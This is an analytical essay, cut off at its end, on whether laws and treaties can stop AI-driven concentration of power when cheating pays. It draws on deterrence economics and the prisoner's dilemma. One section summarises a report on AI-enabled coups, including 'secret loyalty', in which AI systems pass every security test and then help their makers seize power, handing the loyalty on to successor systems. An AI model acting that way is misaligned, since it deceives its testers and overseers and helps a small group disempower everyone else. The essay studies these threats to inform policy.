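# Can AI regulation prevent concentration of power when breaking the rules pays?

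## How could AI concentrate power, and why might rules fail to stop it?

AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and voluntary commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its supporters want it to address many problems, including cybercrime, job losses and concentration of power, which means that a few people, or one organisation, can make decisions for many others with no effective check. They fear that without rules, a company, an official or a state could use advanced AI to put itself beyond anyone else's control. This worry is no longer fringe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, includes it among the risks it covers, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *built for broad benefit* (2026) that it does not want to see "power concentrated among a few companies, governments,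 or individuals".

Many people who worry that AI could concentrate power still doubt that regulation can prevent it. They argue that those best placed to gain such power also gain the most by breaking the rules, so the rules will constrain only those who are honest.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train these systems by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Running the finished system also takes chips, and each extra copy needs more. This computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, is called compute. Compute matters for power because it lets an organisation with a strong model turn money into labour. With more chips, the organisation can put more copies to work without recruiting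 or persuading anyone.

A few firms already dominate AI chipmaking, computing power and the supply of language models to businesses. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces.

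Market shares like these are still a long way from concentration of power. Customers can change supplier, and courts can rule against any of these firms. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This entrenchment distinguishes it from an ordinary monopoly or dictatorship, which rivals, heirs or crowds have usually brought down eventually.

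### Four routes to concentrated power

A company could become more powerful than its own government. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, explains how on the blog Planned Obsolescence, starting from automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build stronger AI systems. When each generation speeds up the next, this is called recursive self-improvement. The leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But how much capability a lead of a few months represents depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 19% more capable than the runner-up's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

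At some point the gap becomes a decisive advantage, a lead so large that others can no longer restrain the leader. Cotra expects police forces and armies to need AI to defend against other people's AI, and if only one company's systems are good enough, they will depend on that company. A chief executive who had trained those systems to take orders from the company would then control the state's own forces. The company could instead keep its best model in-house and use it to develop weapons. As Cotra says, all of this depends on how fast the feedback loop runs. If it is slow, rivals and governments would have time to catch up.

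AI could also concentrate power purely through commerce, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world". An AI monopolist that grew faster than everyone else for long enough would end up with nearly all of the world economy. A company that began with 1% of the economy and doubled in size every year, while the rest grew by 3%, would pass 99% in about fourteen years. No company has ever done this, and other people would have years to object. 80,000 Hours also lists complications that make the outcome less likely.

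An official or head of state has fewer obstacles to seizing power because they are already inside the institutions. AI could free them from relying on people who might refuse to help. A government might train military AI to obey a particular leader instead of the law, and that leader could then use it to cancel an election. Democracies have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence services against their own citizens. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a government might get around those safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

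One state could also come to dominate the others. Amodei compares a very advanced AI system to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thinks that if one country's military controlled such a system and no other country had an equivalent, it would constantly outwit the others. The essay ranks the actors to worry about, in order, as the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. Readers may want to discount this ranking because Amodei is an AI executive, and Amodei admits to some awkwardness about it. But the stated reason for putting companies last is fair, since they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to take power would be illegal or at least highly suspicious.

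Finally, wealth and influence could become concentrated slowly, without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a scenario in which AI takes over paid work and people lose the one asset nobody can confiscate, their labour. Governments get their revenue from the AI sector and, like oil-rich autocracies, depend less on citizens' taxes. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer better state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment in private. Voters may well be content, since they are getting richer.

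Unlike the other routes, the slow route doesn't require anyone to break a rule. A law against secret training runs, for example, would not limit lawful lobbying or profits. The routes can also combine. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert imagined the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. In this scenario, the companies and the government both gain without seizing anything.

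### The people who could refuse

In each of the sudden routes, AI removes the need for other people's cooperation. Large undertakings have always required many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts the number needed to run Amazon at 1.5 million. Each of them can refuse an order, resign, strike or talk to a journalist. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to do it. Amodei writes that current autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they rely on people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check without anyone repealing a law.

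*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup, even in an established democracy. It describes three ways in which AI raises this risk.

Open loyalty is the simplest of the three routes. Military and government leaders replace human staff with AI systems that answer to them alone, so they no longer need anyone's support. The other two are harder for outsiders to see. With secret loyalty, the leaders of an AI project build systems that pass every security test and serve customers properly until those leaders try to take power, then help them do it. If a military bought such systems, the project's leaders could use them to stage a coup. Once AI systems build their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on to them. With exclusive access,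 a few senior people in a company or government keep the most capable AI systems to themselves. These systems surpass humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and the few who control them use them to build up their power until they can seize the rest.

Stead and Hobbs extend the point from states to firms. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders similarly depend on boards and senior executives. AI loyal to the leader could make either group unnecessary.

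History offers some support for the concern that AI could enable coups. 80,000 Hours points to coups in which a few battalions took a country by persuading other forces to stay out of it. It also says that mature democracies almost never have coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that this is because a plotter must win over so many people. That protection would weaken if AI let a plotter succeed with the help of fewer people. This is a plausible inference, but it concerns systems more capable than any that armies now use, and no one has seen it happen.

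There are also good arguments against expecting AI to concentrate power. Automated research may speed things up less than Cotra expects, so that no developer gets far ahead. People with power today will fight to keep it from newcomers. Would-be usurpers may not trust their own AI systems, which could turn on them. And almost everyone loses if a tiny group takes control, including most of today's elites, so a very broad coalition has reason to prevent it. Hadshar calls this last point the strongest objection to her view. She answers that people with a shared interest do not automatically organise to protect it. Checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed, information about AI capabilities and private deals will be scarce by default, wars and unemployment will compete for attention, and the returns on capital may be large enough to buy off many of the people who would otherwise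 resist. Her answer seems right, but it explains how a coalition could fail without showing that it will. It is also the best reason for wanting rules in place beforehand.

### What the proposed rules demand

Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. Use covers AI systems deployed within a country, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing. Koonin thinks governments can regulate this and already do. Development is the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of systems. A rule about how a bank may use AI to judge loan applications will not stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. The rules meant to prevent that mostly concern development, and they differ in what they require of developers or states.

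Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. The developer must tell the public or a regulator what it is doing, typically by publishing a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency and safety duties on frontier developers. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on work were not enough, and that safety advocates had so far concentrated on them because nothing more seemed possible.

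Testing before release goes further, since it gives someone other than the developer a say. In the United States, such testing was still largely voluntary in late 2026. An executive order in June set up a framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators and, as Koonin reports, specified that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company can abandon such commitments without breaking the law.

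In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills or drafts, in Congress by early December, that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place embedded evaluators, government examiners with continuing, employee-like access, inside companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Testing before internal deployment matters because a company could avoid a test that applied only at release by keeping its best system for itself.

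Other rules would limit AI development itself. A government can set a compute threshold and forbid training runs that use more compute than that, or require a license for them. It can also limit automated AI research. The SAFE draft would let a federal testing body limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as enough to ban fully automated research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asks for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

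Chip controls regulate the supply of compute rather than developers' conduct. The main example is the American export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chip controls are attractive partly because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

Treaties would bind states. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA was founded on a bargain in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

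Cotra's two proposals don't fit neatly into these categories, and they target power more directly than most of the others. The first would deny a company exclusive access to its models by requiring it to offer for sale any model it uses internally. The second, aimed at secret loyalty, would require a company to train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

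### The objection, step by step

Set out in premises, the objection to all these rules runs as follows.

1. Control of the most capable AI brings power.
2. Rules against concentration of power must therefore restrain those nearest to that capability.
3. Those same people and organisations gain most by breaking the rules.
4. Others will find the breaches hard to see, or hard to punish.
5. So the rules fail, or they bind only the honest.

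The parties nearest to the capability are power centres, which are organisations or offices that can act on a large scale by their own decision, such as a government, a military or a very large company. Defection is leaving or breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain, openly or in secret. Cheating is defecting in secret while appearing to comply. Verification is how others check whether a party is keeping a rule, and enforcement is how they stop or punish a breach they know about.

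The argument that rules would fail holds only if cheating is both tempting and hard to detect. A large prize for cheating does little harm if others can spot the cheat early and take the prize away. AI looks different from tax or pollution because the prize may include safety from punishment. A court can fine a firm ten years after it hid its emissions, but it might be unable to punish a developer that had secretly reached a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends on the length of the response window, which is the time between the start of a secret breach and the point when others can no longer respond effectively.

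AI companies already have a small financial incentive to drop safety measures. Anthropic's classifiers, which detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users on some models. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that no rule requires companies to keep such filters, so any of them could cut its costs by dropping them. If a 5% saving is tempting, the gain from an unlicensed training run that put a company far ahead of its rivals would be much more tempting.

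In 2023, before the current bills, Chesterman argued in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that the parties best able to regulate AI are the least inclined to do it, and that those who most want regulation have the least power to bring it about. Companies have strong incentives to release more powerful models with few guardrails, and states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. Chesterman also suspected that the largest companies ask for regulation partly in the hope that it will burden their competitors, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. His argument concerns who will write the rules, while the premises above concern who will obey them. The two problems reinforce each other because people strong enough to break a rule are often strong enough to weaken it first. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people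 in authority might simply remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

People mean different things by this objection. In its strong form, the objection is that rules cannot work because the power centres that matter will evade them, however they are drafted. A single rule that had held against a well-placed party with a real chance to gain by cheating would refute this claim.

The middle version of this argument is that rules handicap those who comply. Careful companies and law-abiding states slow down while others don't, so whoever cares least about the rules takes the lead. This is the most worrying version for a legislator, because it implies that a poorly followed rule is worse than no rule. Whether it holds depends on how much compliance slows down those who follow the rules and how large a lead they started with.

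The weak form of the objection is that the rules need verification and enforcement. Hardly anyone would dispute this. Cotra accepts it, writing that both of her proposals would require a third party to verify compliance. The practical difficulty remains, because somebody still has to build the means of checking and give somebody the power to act on what they find.

### Koonin's three constraints

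Koonin's June 2026 paper is the fullest recent statement of the objection. Koonin, who was chief scientist at the oil company BP and then Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy, argues that three features of AI development limit what any system of rules can achieve.

The argument that AI development is hard to verify rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit enrichment plants and inventory uranium, but Koonin claims that AI development leaves no comparable trace. The paper concludes that a government can make developers within its own borders more open and accountable but cannot restrain development worldwide.

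The self-interest constraint concerns states, and Koonin models it on climate policy, where governments signed agreement after agreement and then withdrew, quietly revised their targets or reported compliance while emissions rose. Cutting emissions imposes costs now on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits arrive later and go to everyone, including those who did nothing. Koonin considers AI a harder case because a state that holds back gives up military and intelligence advantages as well as income, and the temptation to defect grows as AI becomes more decisive in war. Koonin sees the same pattern in the history of arms control and export controls: "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not."

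Koonin also argues that a treaty would bind some countries more than others. Outsiders could see whether developers were complying in democracies with open research and the rule of law, but nobody could check in authoritarian states, so compliance there would in effect be optional. A treaty would therefore leave the most worrying actors free and "would constrain their competitors".

The beneficial applications constraint is more about whether a state can keep limits on AI in place than about whether it will cheat. A state that restrains AI gives up better diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons loses a means of mass destruction. The objections would therefore come from oncologists, farmers and teachers rather than weapons scientists, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. Public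 hostility to AI does not change this, the paper argues, because it is overwhelmingly about how companies and agencies use AI and how much energy it consumes, and hardly at all about whether the United States should remain at the frontier. If Koonin is right, a rule could collapse without any secret breach because voters and industries were no longer willing to forgo AI's benefits.

On this account, AI companies could escape even careful domestic supervision. Some reformers want regulators to examine AI companies the way they examine banks. Banks submit to examination because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could instead move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its models for anyone to run.

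Koonin calls a comprehensive treaty futile but still proposes compulsory record-keeping for American developers and narrow international agreements. Others who share Koonin's alarm reach different conclusions, including in two papers Koonin cites from the same institution. In one, the historian Niall Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control. In the other, Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues agree with Koonin that past arms control is a poor template and propose a coalition for defence.

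Koonin's diagnosis has weaknesses as an argument about concentration of power. Koonin describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, but elsewhere in the paper worries about its concentration in a few private companies. Both can be true if the larger number refers to developers of capable systems and the smaller one to developers of the most capable systems. But decisive advantage depends on the most capable systems, and a few companies are easier to monitor than hundreds of institutions.

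Koonin is also too confident that compliance in democracies "would be genuine and observable". A company about to outgrow its government, or a president who expects to command a loyal automated army, would have the same reasons to cheat in Washington as in Beijing. Koonin is thinking of rivalry between states, where the contrast between open and closed societies is natural.

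## When does it pay a company or a person to break a rule?

Whether someone breaks a rule depends partly on what they stand to gain and lose, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. Economists usually analyse that choice as Becker does in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different gains and losses.

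In the simplest version, an offender gains G from the breach, and the authorities catch and convict them with probability p and impose a penalty F. The offender ends up with G if they escape and G − F if they don't. The average outcome is G − pF, so the breach pays when

G > pF

This assumes the offender cares only about the average outcome, not the risk. Becker's own equations measure outcomes in satisfaction rather than money, so they can also describe people who dislike or enjoy risk. They include a catch-all term for other influences, such as the income a person could earn legally and their willingness to break the law.

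The expected fine is the chance of conviction, p, times the fine, F, so a government can halve p, double F and leave the incentive unchanged. Convicting more offenders means paying for more investigators and judges, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few.

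### Why large fines stop working

Offenders may not have the money to pay enormous fines. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used a model of accidents to study people and firms that cannot pay in full what a court orders. If a company can raise only €5 billion, a €50 billion fine deters it no more than a €5 billion fine. Above that amount, only a higher chance of being caught adds to deterrence.

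Delay also weakens fines. Before the European Commission can fine an AI company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are sensible but take time. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year would treat a €900 million fine due in five years as a cost of about €559 million today.

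Some companies can also get much of the gain without breaking the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that developers may have an incentive to keep their models just below a compute threshold. They list many kinds of compute whose place in the count is open to dispute, such as the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing time when it answers, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. A company that exploits such gaps faces no penalty, however large F is.

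### When power protects the offender

Becker's formula assumes that the authorities can still punish an offender once they have caught them, which may not hold when the prize is power. Let q be the chance that, by the time the authorities are ready to punish, the breach has put the offender beyond their reach. The breach then pays when

G > p(1 − q)F

This extension is an illustration, not a published result. When q is zero, it reduces to the ordinary formula. As q approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter.

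G and q will also tend to rise together. A small lead over rivals brings some extra sales and no protection from the law, while a decisive advantage would bring an enormous gain and immunity. Penalties therefore deter the most dangerous breaches least, which is the strongest part of the case that rules will fail.

But for an AI company, q is close to zero for most present rules, because no AI company today could defy the courts of a large country and stay in business there. For a head of state who appoints the prosecutors, q may be high from the start.

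### What the law allows now

The EU's AI Act has the heaviest fines among the main laws on frontier AI. Article 101 (European Commission consolidated text) lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Withholding information or refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model is enough for a fine. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

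Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI built around transparency, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Their maximum penalties are far lower:

- California's limit is $1 million per violation, under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code.
- New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
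- Illinois has the same limits as New York, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. It takes effect on the same day, but its requirement for independent audits starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California's bill originally set a higher maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. In both states, these penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to pay it.

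These state laws also punish a narrow set of acts. A company is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes false statements about its risks, doesn't report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The framework must address the risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through help with biological weapons. It doesn't have to address concentration of power. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk exempts the lawful activity of the federal government. A company that built a large lead and kept its best model for itself would break these laws only if it misreported what it was doing or violated its own framework. It can change the framework, though in New York it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

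### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the legal maximums. Suppose a company can gain a month's lead over its rivals by secretly skipping a test that the law requires. The lead is worth €500 million, the company's turnover is €30 billion, and there is a 30% chance that the authorities catch and convict it.

The EU's maximum fine would be €900 million, well above the gain. But the company expects only a 30% chance of paying it, so the expected penalty is €270 million and breaking the rule is still profitable. If there is also a 50% chance that success would put the company beyond punishment, the expected penalty falls to €135 million. In California, the expected penalty for a single violation is about $0.3 million. If we treat a euro and a dollar as equal, prosecutors would have to prove nearly 1,700 separate violations to cancel out the gain.

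The fine needed to deter this company grows quickly as q rises:

| Chance that success puts the company beyond punishment (q) | Expected cost of the EU's maximum fine | Fine needed to deter | Needed fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €270 million | €1.7 billion | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | €135 million | €3.3 billion | 11% |
| 0.9 | €27 million | €16.7 billion | 56% |
| 0.99 | €2.7 million | €167 billion | 556% |

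Few companies could pay the fines in the last two rows. If this company could raise at most €5 billion, no fine would deter it once q exceeded two-thirds.

Better detection would help, but only if q is low enough. When q is zero, the EU's existing maximum fine deters the company if the chance of conviction is above 56%. Once q exceeds 44%, that fine isn't enough even if detection is certain.

The result depends heavily on the value of the lead, which nobody knows. If a month's lead were worth €50 million, the EU's maximum fine would deter the company even with q at 0.5. Cotra's point about automated research matters because a month's lead is worth more when AI improves faster. A fine that was large enough when legislators set it could be too small within a year or two.

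### Does the size of the penalty matter more than the chance of detection?

In the simple formula, a 10% rise in p deters exactly as much as a 10% rise in F. Judges and others with experience of the courts have long believed that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which usually found the same. His explanation is that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face.

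Those were mostly crimes by individuals, such as burglary and robbery. The evidence for companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Only regulatory policy, which covers inspections and the regulator's resources, had a consistent effect, and only in studies of individuals. Some measures seemed to increase offending. The less rigorous studies found stronger effects, which is a reason to distrust the optimistic ones.

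The same four researchers later published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred offending. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the work as diligent but warned that the underlying studies have limits for most of these tests.

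This modestly supports spending on inspection before raising fines. We can't learn anything about q from it, because firms that fix prices or pollute rivers do not usually become more powerful than the state.

Another difficulty is that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, which may differ from the actual chance. *How to Punish a Corporation* (van Rooij) reports that corporate offenders often don't know how certain or severe punishment is and don't recognise major enforcement cases. Frontier AI companies are few and employ many lawyers, so they probably know more than the average firm, but they will also notice if the rules aren't enforced. The Commission's first move under the AI Act was to send information requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Such requests cost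 the Commission little and may affect how likely companies think punishment is well before any fine.

### The people inside the company

The people who make a company's decisions may gain or lose quite different amounts than the company does. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the law should punish employees when it already punishes the firm. Punishing the company might be enough if it could perfectly control its staff, but the worst a company can usually do to an employee is dismiss them and sue them for what they own.

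Executives who own shares have roughly the same incentives as the company, as long as they keep the shares. In the worked example with q at zero, an executive who owns 1% of the company gains €5 million from the lead and bears €2.7 million of the expected fine. An executive who sells before investigators discover the breach keeps the €5 million, and the remaining shareholders pay the fine. Similarly, an executive who receives a bonus for launching a model early keeps the bonus while the shareholders pay the fine.

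People also break rules for reasons other than money. Some want to be the first to build something extraordinary, or to hold power themselves. Others have careers that depend on pleasing managers who want results. Loyalty can also make a breach feel honourable, particularly to employees who believe that a less careful rival will win if their own company slows down. They may then think that breaking the rule is the right thing to do.

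Criminal liability gives executives a personal reason to follow the rules, because a company can pay their fines but can't serve their prison sentences. The main penalties in the EU and the three states fall on the developer, not its staff, so personal punishment would have to come from other laws, such as those against fraud. Professional standing is a weaker restraint in AI than in law or auditing, because most AI engineers have no licence to lose. But skilled engineers can easily find other jobs, so they risk less by refusing an order or resigning.

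The chief executive and the staff also stand to gain and lose different things. If a plan to seize power succeeds, the chief executive may become very powerful and impossible to punish. An engineer who helped gets only what the chief executive chooses to give them, and goes to prison if the plan fails. Personal penalties could therefore deter the helpers even when they don't deter the leader, but this protection lasts only while the leader needs helpers.

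### Other reasons to obey

The formula so far includes only official penalties. A company that breaks a rule may also lose customers, staff, licences or access to a market. Simpson and colleagues note that damage to a public company's reputation can be a powerful deterrent.

Losing market access could cost a company more than the fines. Suppose the company in the example earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, and a third of that is profit. A year's exclusion would cost it €2.5 billion, nearly three times the maximum fine. With a 0.3 chance of conviction, the expected loss is €750 million, which exceeds the gain from the breach. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is only €375 million. Adding the maximum fine would raise it to €510 million, just enough to deter the company.

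Requiring permission to operate deters companies less if the penalty for ignoring the requirement is small. From January 2027, large developers may not develop or run a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

All these losses depend on someone discovering the breach, and they shrink as the offender's power grows. Customers can't leave a company that has no serious rival, and threats to resign won't deter a company that no longer needs its staff.

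The restraint that comes from legitimacy doesn't depend on p or q, because many people obey rules they consider fair even when nobody is watching. Officials can weaken legitimacy by how they enforce a rule. Van Rooij warns that people may respect the law less and break it more when they learn that punishment is rare or the procedure is unfair. Legitimacy also isn't enough on its own, because the person most willing to seize power is unlikely to have the strongest conscience. It works better on the many others whose help that person needs.

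### Acting before the power exists

Rules can apply before anyone has gained a decisive advantage. Licensing large training runs and testing models before internal use both apply while the company still needs customers, banks and electricity, and while q is small.

Early detection both raises p and lowers q. In the earlier example, where p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, tripling the EU's maximum fine to €2.7 billion raises the company's expected penalty to €405 million, which is still too little to make the breach unprofitable. If the fine stays at €900 million but inspectors catch nine breaches in ten, usually early enough to cut q to 0.1, the expected penalty rises to €729 million and the breach no longer pays.

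A breach that hasn't yet harmed anyone looks minor, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider gravity and proportionality when it sets a fine. The Commission is therefore least likely to impose the maximum fine early, when it would work best.

Regulators can avoid much of this problem if they can stop the project as well as fine the company. Economists use the term "incapacitation" for taking away an offender's ability to do harm, and Polinsky and Shavell include it in their survey of enforcement theory. In the example with early inspection, it would take a fine of about €617 million to deter a company that kept its lead after conviction. If the regulator also stopped the project and the company lost the whole gain, a fine of about €117 million, or 0.4% of its turnover, would be enough.

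## Can rivals keep an agreement that each could gain by breaking?

A regulator can stop only projects it has authority over. Nobody has that authority over two rival states, and companies in different countries may answer to different regulators. If such rivals agree to hold back, each has to rely on the other's interest in keeping the agreement.

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that originated at the American research organisation RAND in the 1950s (*The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND, 2025). Police question two partners in crime separately. Each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. If both stay silent, both get short sentences. But each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

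Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same structure to show how supporters of an AI race see the choice between states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

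Only the ranking of these numbers matters. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A treaty doesn't change these numbers if either side can sign it and then race in secret.

The AI race between states remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as they care more about being ahead than about a danger they share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state measures its security by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a state that slows down to make its systems safer becomes less secure unless its rival slows down too.

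### How racing affects safety

Developers can also choose how carefully they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

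A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. With n teams, each then chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams means less care because a team's carelessness only does harm if that team wins. With many rivals it probably won't win, so it has less reason to worry about its own precautions, while the advantage from cutting a corner stays the same.

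If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving the enmity would lead two teams to take every precaution, but five teams would still run a 60% risk.

The danger is greater if every team knows every other team's skill, and the 50% and 80% become 67% and 83%. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows, because a close second would cut corners to overtake it. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

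This result doesn't necessarily count against making AI companies more open, because the teams in the model have no agreement to keep and choose only once. They can use information about each other only to decide how many corners to cut. Rivals who have an agreement can also use such information to notice a breach and respond.

### Why repeated dealing helps, and when it stops helping

States and companies deal with each other for years, so each can hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. With the payoffs in the table, a cheater gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 1 in every later round, because both sides then get 2 instead of 3. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the parties value each round at least half as much as the one before it.

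The threat of a long race is a weaker deterrent if a single breach might win a decisive advantage. Suppose that a successful cheat escapes the later race and collects 4 in every round from then on. If a breach has a 25% chance of succeeding, the parties must value each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before for the agreement to hold. If the chance is 50%, the agreement fails however patient the parties are.

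*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how well the threat works without a decisive advantage. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. They can race or keep pace with safety research. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

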